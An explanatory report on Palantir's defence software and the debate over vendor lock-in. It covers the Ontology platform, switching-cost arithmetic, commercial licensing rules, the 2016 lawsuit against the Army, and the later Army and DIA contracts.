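# Palantir's Pentagon contracts and the argument over vendor lock-in

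## What Palantir sells the military and how a buyer becomes locked in

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells data and artificial intelligence software to governments and large businesses. It started in 2003 with tools for US intelligence agencies investigating terrorism. In 2025 it took in $4.5 billion, 54% of it from government customers, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. It is one of the Pentagon's main suppliers of such software. The Army's Vantage platform for readiness, logistics, personnel and finance data runs on Palantir's products, and commanders across the services use the company's Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting.

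Critics say the result is vendor lock-in, in which a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost more, even when a rival is cheaper or better. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military mostly rents its AI tools and so has little capacity to control or oversee them. The U.S. Army (2025) defended its agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, by citing volume discounts and its freedom to buy only what it needs. Palantir was itself an outsider in 2016, when it sued the Army for the chance to sell it software.

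### One set of objects over many databases

A military service keeps its records in many separate databases. One may list a truck by serial number, another by the unit that drives it, and a third by its place in a repair queue. Foundry, Palantir's basic data platform, connects to these databases and combines their data. Engineers then map the data onto what the company calls the Ontology, a shared model of the things the organisation deals with.

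The model uses a few basic terms, which Palantir's *Core concepts* defines. An object type defines an entity or event, and a property defines one of its characteristics. A link type defines a relationship between two object types, and an action type defines how users can change an object. For an army, "vehicle" could be an object type, with fuel level as a property and a link to the object type "unit". An action might let a mechanic mark the vehicle unfit for service and send that change to the older maintenance system.

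Users search for objects, analyse them and build their own applications on top of them with the tools in Palantir's *Ontology building*, while programmers write functions that encode the organisation's rules. Another product, AIP, connects other companies' large language models to the same objects and lets the models use the actions as tools. Gotham adds applications for defence and intelligence work, and Apollo delivers updates to software running in the cloud or on the customer's own servers.

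US Central Command's version of Palantir's Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On one screen, an operator can select a target that an AI model has detected, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. A successor to Palantir would have to rebuild that integration, so Maven tends to become harder to replace as it becomes more useful.

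### Where the cost of leaving builds up

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving data, workflows, training and security approvals to another supplier's system. Here it begins with the data pipelines, the programs that fetch, clean and update each source. A new supplier has to reconnect every source and then reproduce the object model. Reproducing the model takes judgement as well as programming, because somebody has to decide which of three systems holds the correct fuel figure, what counts as "ready", and who may see which field. A customer and its engineers settle such questions over years of use, and some of the answers may exist only as settings in the software.

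Workflows also make it harder to leave. Users can build their own applications, so every office that has done so could lose work in a move, and a central programme manager may not know about all of it. Palantir tells investors that the speed with which users can try out ideas "is what makes the software stick." Staff would also have to learn the new system, and a careful commander would pay to run both systems side by side for a while.

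Palantir tells investors that high installation costs, the risk of failure and complicated data raise the barriers to entry for competitors, and that it seeks out projects of this kind. It also complains that it faces the same barrier itself, because some officials at potential customers have "vested interests in the continued use of internally developed or existing software".

Software also needs a security accreditation, or official approval, to operate on a classified network, and a dispute in 2026 gave some idea of the work involved. In February the Trump administration blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude powered Maven's language features, after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not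 easily turn on other models because integrating with classified systems takes a lot of work.

By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. Sankar has an interest in claiming that the replacement went smoothly, since Palantir advertises its platform as open to any model. But even if he is right, the Pentagon replaced only one component that plugs into the platform, and the pipelines, objects and applications stayed in place.

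### What a commercial licence gives the government

The remaining source of lock-in is legal. US agencies must prefer commercial items, meaning products already on the open market, where practicable, and Palantir sells its software as a commercial item. The Pentagon therefore buys it under much the same rules as an office program, set out in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under its *Policy* on commercial software (section 227.7202-1), officials take the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, unless it conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. They may not require the vendor to hand over technical information that it does not normally give customers, except information documenting modifications that the vendor made at government expense. Nor may they require it to give up extra rights to modify, reproduce or disclose the software.

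The companion section, DFARS's *Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* (227.7202-3), limits the government to the rights in the licence. If the government needs more, it must negotiate for them and write them into the contract. Public funding does not by itself give the government ownership of a commercial product, which helps to explain Toh and Mullins's complaint that taxpayers paid for Maven's development while Palantir owns the platform and licenses it back.

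In a 2023 rulemaking, companies told the Department of Defense that planning for "all necessary license rights" should not extend to commercial software, because it would deter new suppliers and conflict with how the industry licenses its products. The current rule asks officials to consider such factors when they set their negotiating goals, but leaves the ban on compelling the vendor in place. Officials can still plan and bargain, and their bargaining position is best before the first office has moved its data into the software.

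The government keeps its data when it uses Palantir, which describes its business as software with which customers integrate data they already have. But the government does not own the software that organises the data. If the Army ended its licence and took away a complete copy of its vehicle records, it would have the rows and columns but would lose the running system that identifies a given row as a truck, ties the truck to a unit, shows it only to authorised people and lets a mechanic change its status. Even with a full written description of the object model, the Army would need other software to run it and someone to rewrite the applications.

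### How much a locked-in buyer will pay

Simple arithmetic puts a limit on what the supplier can do with this position. Suppose a rival charges q a year for an equally good product, moving to it costs S once, and the buyer plans over T years. Leaving costs qT + S over the whole period. If the incumbent charges p a year, staying costs pT. The buyer stays as long as pT is no more than qT + S, so the highest price the incumbent can charge is about

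p = q + S/T

This ignores discounting, which would push the limit up a little, because the cost of moving comes first and the savings come later.

In a hypothetical case, a rival offers a data platform for $80 million a year, switching to it would cost $120 million, and the agency plans over four years. The incumbent can charge up to $110 million a year, $30 million more than the rival, before the agency gains by leaving. With a ten-year horizon the limit falls to $92 million, and with a one-year horizon it rises to $200 million. The one-year case matters for a buyer funded by annual budgets, because an official who has to find the whole $120 million this year may be unable to switch even if later savings would exceed that cost.

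The formula also helps show where Palantir's critics and defenders disagree. If the incumbent's product is worth $20 million a year more to the agency than a rival's, the limit in the four-year case becomes $130 million. An outsider who sees the agency paying $105 million cannot tell from the price alone whether the extra $25 million buys quality or reflects the difficulty of switching. Finding out requires a working rival for comparison and an honest estimate of S.

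A locked-in buyer has not necessarily made a bad bargain. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that lock-in gives vendors lucrative market power later, and that firms compete beforehand to win it with introductory offers and price wars. In the invented example, the premium adds up to $120 million over four years, and bidders who foresee it might give much of that back in early discounts. Farrell and Klemperer say this "competition for the market" can adequately replace ordinary competition, but they think incompatible products more often soften competition and strengthen the incumbent. A good outcome for the buyer also depends on having several bidders at the start and on later needs not far outgrowing the original deal.

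Palantir's accounts are consistent with customers being either locked in or satisfied. The company often provides its platforms for short pilots at little or no cost. Its three largest customers in 2025 had been with it for ten years on average, and average revenue from its top twenty customers rose from $64.6 million in 2024 to $93.9 million.

Palantir also warns investors that many customers may terminate at any time for convenience, that some large ones have cut their spending or left, and that it has historically not collected the full value of its contracts. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, but the departures and the shortfall have already happened, and they count against any claim that customers cannot leave. The right to terminate, however, only spares the agency a penalty for leaving and does not reduce S.

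### Reading the contract figures

Headlines usually give a contract's ceiling, the most that the government may spend under it. The Army's $10 billion figure is a ceiling, which the Army called the maximum potential value, "not any specific obligations or commitments." Obligations, the money that the government has legally committed to pay, are a better guide to how much business Palantir has won. The company had received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, roughly half through contracts without competition, according to the GovTribe data in Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). A ceiling still matters for lock-in because offices can keep adding orders up to that limit without a new contract.

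In August 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", which told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services through March 2027. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reported that Feinberg did not identify the products or the source of the money. Until someone places an order, the memo only instructs officials to find the money.

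A sole-source award, a contract given to one company without competition, needs a written legal justification. The main grounds are urgency, the existence of only one responsible source, critical follow-on work and national security. Defense One pointed out that Feinberg's memo cited none of them, but this proves little by itself because the justification belongs with the contract or order. HigherGov, a contract database, lists the existence of only one responsible source as the ground for one licence order under the Army agreement. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that memos like Feinberg's are standard practice and "not exclusive to any single vendor", but declined to name another company that had received one through the same programme.

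Lock-in can help create that ground. Procurement law lets officials treat the original contractor as the only source for certain follow-on work if switching contractors would duplicate substantial costs that the government would not recover through competition. This test is close to comparing S with the savings from a cheaper rival. An agency that ignored the cost of leaving when it first bought can later cite that cost as its reason not to hold a competition.

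### Protections, and what the auditors found

The usual protections affect different parts of the formula. Data export rights and open interfaces (published connections that other companies' software can use) reduce S. Export rights help most when they cover the object definitions, permissions and change history as well as the raw records. Keeping several suppliers costs more in the short run but makes q a real offer. A funded exit plan estimates S and sets that money aside. A right to terminate is hard to use without such a plan.

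In *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how well the Pentagon manages part of this problem. It interviewed officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force and from six cloud computing projects about restrictive licences, which limit where or how a customer can run software. All three services and two of the projects reported harm. Some vendors charged extra for running their software on another company's cloud. Another vendor sold the first licences cheaply, then charged more for additional ones than the original purchase had cost. Officials could not say how much any of these practices had cost them.

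One project team had encountered no restrictive terms, but the size and design of its system had in effect locked it in. The team told GAO that changing cloud provider would be "cost prohibitive". This case comes closest to the worry about Palantir, although the auditors named no vendors and gave none a chance to respond. Their sample was small and concerned cloud software, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The teams on the other four projects reported no effects, probably because they had built their systems in the cloud from the start.

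The Pentagon already had some written protections against lock-in. Its Enterprise Software Initiative, which negotiates department-wide licences, offered buyers fifteen recommended clauses and a model agreement that lets them move licences between cloud providers without charge. All of its agreements for online software services addressed data ownership. GAO later reviewed six federal agencies and found that one had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its own data when the contract ended. But the Pentagon had no guidance on analysing and reducing the effects of restrictive licences, and none of the six projects had fully done either. GAO recommended that the department write such guidance, and it agreed.

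The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, took almost three years to issue an instruction, *Information Technology Category Management* (2026), which took effect on 29 July 2026. Only one sentence of its procedures covers restrictive practices affecting cloud computing, and it makes a working group responsible for seeing that they "are minimized or eliminated where possible". The procedures contain no method for estimating what those practices cost. A second instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), followed in September. It requires the department's offices to design modular software that can work with other systems and move between them. It also directs the offices to use existing and commercial software before they develop anything new, which favours whatever they have already installed.

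The House passed a bill in December 2025 that would make agencies fully assess their software licensing, and sent it to the Senate, according to Rep. Shontel Brown's *Rep. Brown Legislation to Save Taxpayer Dollars Passes House* (2025).

Far more of the July instruction covers enterprise agreements, single contracts through which many offices buy a company's products on shared terms. Offices must use them as far as practical, and the working group's success depends partly on how many offices sign up. Other companies besides Palantir also benefit. Six days before the instruction took effect, the department announced a directly awarded agreement with the database company Oracle, worth nearly $7 billion over up to ten years. The Department of War's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026) put the expected savings at $441 million or more. Pooling purchases gives the Pentagon more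 bargaining power over price, but it also means that more offices would have to switch suppliers if the company later raised it.

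## The 2016 lawsuit against the Army and the law behind it

In 2016 the Army was about to commit to another supplier for six years, excluding Palantir, whose product some soldiers wanted. The dispute concerned the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's main system for processing intelligence from many kinds of sensor and passing it to units in the field. After the fighting in Kuwait and Iraq in the early 1990s, the Pentagon wanted the services to have ground systems that could share such information.

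The first version of DCGS-A, Increment 1, combined about a hundred commercial products with government and open-source programs and the code that joined them. By late 2015 the Army was using it worldwide, but Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, wrote that its data architecture was over ten years old and close to obsolete, "with no growth margin". Defense News put the cost of developing DCGS-A at $3 billion over more than a decade. Palantir, which had an interest in making the figure large, alleged in its lawsuit that the Army had spent about $6 billion over fifteen years.

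Soldiers, particularly in Afghanistan, repeatedly asked to use Palantir while the Army was still fixing faults in its own system. The court file contained three formal requests for the platform from military personnel, one of which said that Palantir "offers a solution that meets all of our requirements". Palantir also told the Army that it ran 25 deployments for the Marine Corps, with more than 15,000 accounts at peak use. This was good evidence of demand, but not of how Palantir's product would compare with the replacement the Army planned to build.

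### A contract to develop software

On 23 December 2015 the Army invited bids for Increment 2. It wanted a single contractor to design the data architecture, develop the software and integrate the whole system. *Fed. Circuit Urged To Make Army Consider Palantir Software* (Stanley, 2018) put the contract at $206 million.

The Army's terms left no practical way to offer a finished product. The Army would reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee, which suits work that nobody can price in advance, but agencies have to buy commercial items at a fixed price. Bidders also had to follow the government's Cost Accounting Standards. Palantir sold only at fixed prices and had no accounting system that met those standards.

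The government's lawyers later said that Palantir could have bid like anyone else. Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, called that argument "somewhat disingenuous". She explained in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016) that the Army could not have accepted a bid that departed from the solicitation's material terms. Palantir might still have sold its software to the winning bidder, since the Army told bidders to reuse commercial products as far as they could, but the winner would have decided whether to use it.

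The Army's own advisers had suggested a different approach. In July 2014 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, recommended buying a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform, then adding other applications. A year later Army analysts compared three options and gave the highest score to a mix of commercial software and tools built to government specifications.

The Army sent companies three requests for information, asking mainly about their experience managing development projects and whether small businesses could do the work. Palantir answered every time by urging the Army to buy an existing platform. After the first round, Army staff judged Palantir capable of supplying data and workflow management, and partly capable of data fusion (combining information from different sources) and cyber intelligence. After the second, Palantir was the only one of 43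 respondents they labelled "non-responsive", because it had given no examples of relevant development experience.

In July 2015 the Army concluded that it could not buy Increment 2 as a commercial product. It said the market did not offer data fusion, intelligence support for cyber operations, or an upgrade to the backbone connecting the services' systems. Palantir, which is now accused of locking in the military itself, responded that the plan would "lock the Army into an irrelevant and unusable 'flagship' intelligence architecture" for a decade.

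### Why GAO sided with the Army

Palantir filed a bid protest, a formal challenge to a government purchase, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 16 February 2016, the day bids were due. It wanted the Army to buy a commercial data platform first and then hire others to integrate it and develop any features it lacked.

The Army's best argument was that somebody had to be responsible for making the parts work together. A senior Army contracting official testified that if the government picked the components and handed them to a separate integrator, it would implicitly guarantee that they worked and fit together. The government would then bear the risk if they did not. If one contractor chose and joined the parts, that risk would stay with the contractor.

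The official also said that the contractor would have to make the connecting code available to the government, which would have paid for it. The Army could then support the system after development ended. A commercial licence normally doesn't give the buyer such code, so the Army could reasonably claim that its plan would make it less dependent on the supplier.

GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016), issued on 18 May, denied the protest. It held that agencies have discretion to decide their needs and how to meet them, and that the Army had done adequate market research. GAO considered a single integrator reasonable because only some of the required features were commercially available, and it found that Palantir's disagreement did not make the Army's judgement unreasonable.

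### The step the Army had skipped

Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 30 June 2016. GAO's decisions do not bind that court. The company relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, then section 2377 of title 10 of the US Code. To the maximum extent practicable, the Act requires agencies to define their needs so that sellers of commercial items can compete, and to buy commercial items that meet those needs. Before inviting bids on all but small contracts, officials must research the market. They must then use the results to determine whether there are commercial items that:

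- meet the agency's requirements;
- could meet them if someone modified the product; or
- could meet them if the agency changed its requirements to a reasonable extent.

In its 2015 market research report, the Army said that significant parts of Increment 2 were not commercially available, but it did not discuss modifying a product or relaxing a requirement. The day after Palantir sued, two Army contracting officials signed a fuller determination. They added signals intelligence, human intelligence and other military capabilities to the list of missing features, and said that no combination of commercial items would suffice. The Army had issued the solicitation six months earlier.

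Horn ruled for Palantir in court on 31 October 2016 and issued a written opinion three days later. She held that the Army had acted arbitrarily, and she permanently barred it from awarding a contract under that solicitation. The Army had to comply with the Act before it could award an Increment 2 contract. According to Palantir's lawyer, Hamish Hume, she made no finding of bias or bad faith.

The Army's project manager had told Horn that soldiers "desperately needed" the new data architecture. She replied that the Army had a working system and already expected a long development period. But an award would probably shut Palantir out for at least five years. Horn was protecting a competitor from one effect of lock-in, though she did not use the term.

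The government appealed and, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), presented the dispute as a case of first impression, meaning one that raised a new legal question. It argued that Horn had added to the Act by writing that officials should "fully investigate" and "evaluate" commercial products. On 7 September, three Federal Circuit judges rejected this argument in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). They read Horn's words as synonyms for the Act's word "determine".

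The government also pointed to its analysts' comparison of the three options, but the analysts had favoured a mix that included commercial software, and the Army had not used their work to determine whether it could adapt a commercial product. The judges found evidence that Palantir might be able to provide data fusion and cyber intelligence and connect to the existing backbone. The Act does not require officials to write down their determination, but a court has to be able to follow their reasoning, and the Army had dismissed commercial products "with scant explanation".

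The argument for a single integrator failed, but the judges did not decide whether it was right. They held only that the Army had to consider commercial products properly before choosing custom development, not that buying a platform separately would be cheaper or safer. They wrote that they were "not suggesting that the Army must choose Palantir", and the Army could still choose another company, or develop its own software if it could justify doing so.

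Schooner (2018), in *Commercial Products and Services*, traced the disagreement between GAO and the courts to the word "shall". GAO had let the Army decide how to use its research, while the judges said the Army had to use it. Schooner, a law professor at George Washington University, worried that the court's standard was too low, because agencies might have to follow commercial buying procedures even when no commercial product would meet their needs. He thought the ruling might do little more than give officials extra paperwork and prove a Pyrrhic victory for Palantir.

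### What the Army bought afterwards

The victory proved valuable, at least for Palantir. In March 2018, while the appeal was pending, the Army chose Palantir and the defence contractor Raytheon to compete for DCGS-A orders under a contract with an $876 million ceiling. It picked Palantir's software over Raytheon's a year later. Palantir competed against BAE Systems under a second contract, with a ceiling of $823 million, and the Army chose Palantir again in 2021.

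Only two companies could bid for the orders under each contract. This limited competition, but the Army could compare real products before committing, which the 2015 solicitation would have made difficult. Each choice also probably made Palantir harder to replace.

*Palantir invokes its favorite law again*, an article in the trade publication Washington Technology, credits the Army win with speeding up Palantir's federal growth. Palantir entered the publication's ranking of the top 100 federal contractors in 2021, at number 92 with $262.7 million in prime contracts. By 2026 it was at number 40 with more than $1 billion. The lawsuit can explain only part of that rise, since Palantir was winning business across the government in those years.

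### Three protests against the Defense Intelligence Agency

Palantir has since used the same law against the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence on foreign militaries. In 2025 it protested DIA's plan to use a sole-source contract to continue Prometheus, a project to develop specialised data-analysis software. Prometheus had begun under Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that funds research by small companies. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir challenges DIA's sole-source contract plan* (2025), DIA said it could not hold a competition because it lacked software rights and documentation that it could share with competitors. Palantir replied that proper research would have found commercial alternatives.

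DIA took corrective action, meaning it agreed to revisit its plan, and the protest ended without a ruling. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2025), a docket entry from 30 July that fits the case, lists the protest as dismissed. A year later, DIA had apparently still not issued a replacement solicitation.

The second dispute concerned the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which DIA has been developing for eight years. According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, MARS is due to replace a military intelligence database that is more than thirty years old and needs a lot of manual work. Axios' *Scoop* reported in May 2026 that Palantir accused DIA of wasting money by building MARS from scratch, with unreliable results. DIA answered that MARS "used predominantly commercial off the shelf software" in a modular, open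 design. A senior Trump administration official told Axios that the government could cancel MARS and rethink it.

GAO dismissed what appears to be this protest on 3 June. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026) does not name the programme, but it lists the buyer as the Federal Acquisition Service, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies. HigherGov's *MARS ADOS* (2026) lists the same buyer for MARS support and modernisation work worth $1 billion to $2 billion, so the protest is probably about that work. GAO published no reason for the dismissal. OrangeSlices AI's *Protest Dismissed* cautions that a dismissal often means the government has begun to address the complaint, so the dismissal does not show that Palantir lost.

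On 20 July Palantir challenged DIA's plan to commission custom software for Advanced Systems for Technical Research and Analysis (ASTRA), an AI platform for intelligence analysis. DIA withdrew the solicitation four days later to review its strategy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*. The article traces the case to a protest in May and gives its docket number as B-424519.1. But GAO assigns that number to the GSA solicitation, so the article seems to have merged the MARS and ASTRA disputes. A separate GAO entry posted on 27 August, *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026), lists a protest against DIA as dismissed. Both the agency and the date fit ASTRA.

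GAO did not decide in any of these cases whether DIA had broken the law. But DIA reconsidered Prometheus and withdrew ASTRA soon after Palantir protested, so the company can change an agency's plans without winning a ruling.

The Act is harder to apply to MARS because, if DIA's description is accurate, both sides can claim to favour commercial software. DIA would assemble many commercial parts around its own design, while Palantir would supply one commercial platform. DIA's approach would give the agency more integration work, but a modular system should let it replace one part at a time. Palantir's platform could be quicker to install but harder to take apart later.

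### Getting in and being replaced

The Army case supports Palantir's view that the law opened a closed market. The Army had written its solicitation for companies that develop software to order, and without the injunction one of them would probably have held the contract for six years.

Custom-built software can also lock in a buyer. Prometheus is the clearest example, because DIA said it could not invite competitors to take over software the government had paid to develop. The Army had planned for this problem by requiring access to the connecting code, but that would have helped only if the code was well documented and other engineers could maintain it. Critics of Palantir therefore cannot assume that the Army would have found a custom system easier to leave.

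But the Act does little to keep the winner replaceable. Before placing large orders, officials must repeat their market research and determine whether a commercial item can meet the need. Once an agency has installed Palantir, the answer is plainly yes. The Act does not require officials to estimate or reduce the cost of switching to another vendor, so an agency can comply with it and still become more dependent on Palantir every year.

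Agencies can also buy outside the ordinary procurement rules. In 2018, lawyers at Arnold & Porter, quoted by Schooner, warned that heavier duties under those rules might push agencies towards "other transactions", flexible agreements that are harder to challenge in court. The Pentagon's obligations for prototypes and production under such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO figures cited by Inside Unmanned Systems. Congress expanded the Pentagon's authority to use these agreements over the same period, which probably explains more of the growth than the Palantir ruling.

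Palantir has benefited from this route. It used an other transaction with the Army Research Lab to develop GARNET, a platform on which intelligence analysts can build their own data tools. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then gave Palantir a sole-source award to put GARNET into production, and BAE Systems protested. Washington Technology's *New defense law helps NGA fend off contract protest* (2025) reported that the agency responded by giving Palantir the same contract under a different legal authority, dating from 2023.

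## The Army's Vantage platform, the $10 billion agreement and awards without competition

The 2016 ruling helped Palantir sell to the Army. The Army's data platform, Vantage, shows how hard it is to rely less on the company. Officials spent two years planning to do so.

In December 2019 the Army awarded Palantir a production agreement for Vantage worth up to $458 million. In January 2023 Gabe Camarillo, then under secretary of the Army, said the next contract would go to several vendors so the Army could pick the best product for each use. He expected awards around the end of that year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pivoting to multi-vendor approach, Army eyes data platform awards in late 2023* (2023).

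The Army was still gathering ideas that November. Breaking Defense's *Army asks industry for best acquisition approach for Vantage data platform re-compete* described a planned replacement, Army Data Platform 2.0, with a data layer "available for any vendor technology". By autumn 2024 the Army wanted a contract with up to five vendors, who would keep competing for orders. Palantir could presumably have been one of them. One of the Army's stated goals, reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, was to "eliminate vendor lock".

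### A contract to buy time

The old agreement was running out before the replacement was ready. On 20 November 2024 the Army announced that it would negotiate only with Palantir to continue Vantage, and set a deadline of 22 November. It explained that Palantir was the only supplier, had no authorised resellers and "holds proprietary rights", according to HigherGov's *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP*. This was true, but mainly because the Army had described its need as more of Palantir's software rather than a data platform, which many companies might be able to supply.

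The Army signed the new contract on 13 December. It was worth $400.7 million over four years, or about $1,000 a year for each of roughly 100,000 users before any extras, and had a ceiling of $618.8 million. Army officials told Defense One (*Army eyes data platform upgrade for 2025*) that the contract added no features. They wanted time to plan the replacement while Vantage kept running.

The contract also required all data, workflows and visualisations to migrate to the new platform. This is a stronger protection than the right to export data, since workflows are among the hardest things to move. But the requirement was of little use until the new platform existed, and an Army spokesperson said the service was still working on a migration strategy.

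The Army paused the competition indefinitely on 26 March 2025 while it reviewed the programme's strategy (HigherGov, *Amendment 2*, 2024). The Army has apparently not revived the plan.

### Lock-in or a general halt

The hold was part of a wider Army review of its largest pending technology purchases. It came six days after President Trump signed an executive order to shift some contracting to the General Services Administration. Lisbeth Perez of the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the largest purchase affected was a multibillion-dollar contract for professional services, unrelated to Palantir. At about the same time, the Army cancelled a planned $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

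The Pentagon's own data platform, Advana, had a similar history. In 2021 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company, won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand it. Officials later planned to spend up to $15 billion over ten years with a range of companies. DefenseScoop's *Future of Advana data platform unclear* reports that they cancelled the draft solicitation in July 2025 and gave no reason when asked. The cancellation spared Booz Allen from competition, so it would be wrong to treat the Vantage hold as a special favour to Palantir.

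But the general halt cannot explain the sole-source contract, which the Army signed three months before the executive order. The more likely cause is that the competition was running late and the Army could not switch off a system with 100,000 users. Buyers often become locked in through planning failures like this. The halt then stopped the one project that might have reduced the Army's dependence.

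Satisfied users are another possible explanation, though the evidence comes mostly from the Army's own publicity. The Army said more than 300 people joined a five-day contest in April 2026 to build AI workflows on Vantage with Palantir's tools. An earlier contest drew over 200. However, the Army acknowledged in *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'* that many soldiers and leaders did not know about valuable tools already on the platform, and that units had wasted resources building their own versions.

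Soldiers who volunteer to build on Vantage probably find it useful. Everything they build there also makes it harder for the Army to leave, so satisfaction and lock-in can grow together. A contract with five vendors would have helped distinguish the two, because offices starting new projects could have chosen a rival.

### One agreement in place of 75 contracts

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that can last up to ten years and has a ceiling of $10 billion. It merged 75 contracts, including 15 on which Palantir was the prime contractor and 60 on which it supplied software through another company. Other Defense Department agencies can also order from the agreement. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Nextgov that the Army would use it to buy both Vantage and its intelligence data platform (*The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is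 a harbinger*).

Garciga and Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, argued for the deal in DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*. Different offices had been buying the same software separately, sometimes at different prices. "If I buy 100, I should get a discount," Moyer said. Contractors that resold Palantir's software had also added their own charges, which the agreement removes. When software came as part of a larger system, the Army did not always know whose software it was. With a central contract, officials should at least be able to see how much they depend on Palantir, which they would need to know before planning an exit.

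The Army also expects to waste less. Gabe Chiulli, an Army technology chief, said the service used to buy licences for expected growth and could now buy them as people needed them. In Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*, Moyer compared the agreement to an à la carte menu. The Army was negotiating 10 to 15 similar agreements with other companies.

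Moyer said the Army had promised to spend a minimum amount, which she did not disclose. After that, she said, if a better deal or competitor appeared, "we can come off it without any repercussions." Garciga said the Army could "gracefully exit" because it would not have invested much unrecoverable capital.

Both officials were describing the contract, and they seem to be right about it. A buyer that pays as it goes loses less on unused licences when it leaves, but it still has to pay the cost of switching, which neither official estimated.

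The volume discounts could make it harder for the Army to replace Palantir one programme at a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Army orders Palantir software with a list price of $300 million a year. It gets 15% off everything if its orders reach $280 million at list price, and 10% off if they don't, so it pays $255 million. A rival offers to take over one programme for $22 million, compared with Palantir's discounted price of $25.5 million. If the Army accepts, its remaining orders fall to $270 million and it loses the larger discount. It then pays Palantir $243 million and the rival $22 million, for a total of $265 million, which is $10 million more than it paid before.

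The effect would mostly disappear if the larger discount applied only to purchases above the threshold. Garciga said that "the larger we get, the bigger the discount", but the officials did not explain how the Army would calculate the discount.

### What the Army promised about competition

The Army wrote in its notice of intent, published by BidNet Direct, that the agreement would "NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs". It promised to reassess the arrangement every 18 to 24 months. Moyer said that companies would still compete for new programmes, and that the Army would use the agreement's prices if a winning bid included Palantir's software.

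In the notice, the Army justified dealing only with Palantir partly by stating that no other company could directly provide Palantir's full range of products with the necessary security authorisations. As with Vantage, the Army had defined its need as Palantir's software. It also cited existing connections with hundreds of military systems. These connections benefit users, but they are also a large part of what a competitor would have to rebuild.

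The Army described the contracts it was merging as ones that Palantir had won through "rigorous competitive selection". But it had awarded the Vantage contract without competition less than eight months earlier.

### The orders so far

The $10 billion agreement is with Palantir alone, so any competition for an order has to take place before an office decides to use the agreement. At least one licence order under it went to Palantir as the only responsible source. The public record of individual awards is incomplete.

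Three Army awards to Palantir between December 2025 and September 2026 add up to about $244 million:

- **Vantage, $68.9 million.** HigherGov (2025) lists this one-year order from December 2025 as not competed. It probably belongs to the 2024 Vantage contract, since the same contracting office placed it almost exactly a year later.
- **TITAN, $127 million.** The Army chose Palantir in 2024 to develop this targeting system, which gathers sensor data on trucks in the field. The new money pays Palantir to lead production of eight more units, according to Giangreco (2026), in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*. Anduril, a defence technology company, received another $65 million.
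- **Ammunition management, $48.1 million.** Palantir beat other companies in a three-phase contest for software to replace nine older systems, as described by Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*.

None of these reports places the award under the enterprise agreement, so the total covers only part of what the Army is buying from Palantir. The Vantage order, at least, suggests that the Army kept using older contracts after it announced the merger.

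The ammunition contract is the best evidence for Moyer's claim that competition continues. The contest lasted six weeks, and the Army judged vendors partly on how well they could combine data from old, incompatible systems. This is what Palantir does best, and it already had connections to many Army databases. A short contest on these terms favors an incumbent, but a rival could still have won.

### The memo headed "Funding Palantir"

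The Army agreement let offices decide how much to buy. But in his August 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million for one named company. He also told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to look for ways to fund the work from April 2027 to the end of 2028, DefenseScoop reported.

Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. He wrote that this had already led to improvements, but he named no contract and cited no legal ground for avoiding a competition.

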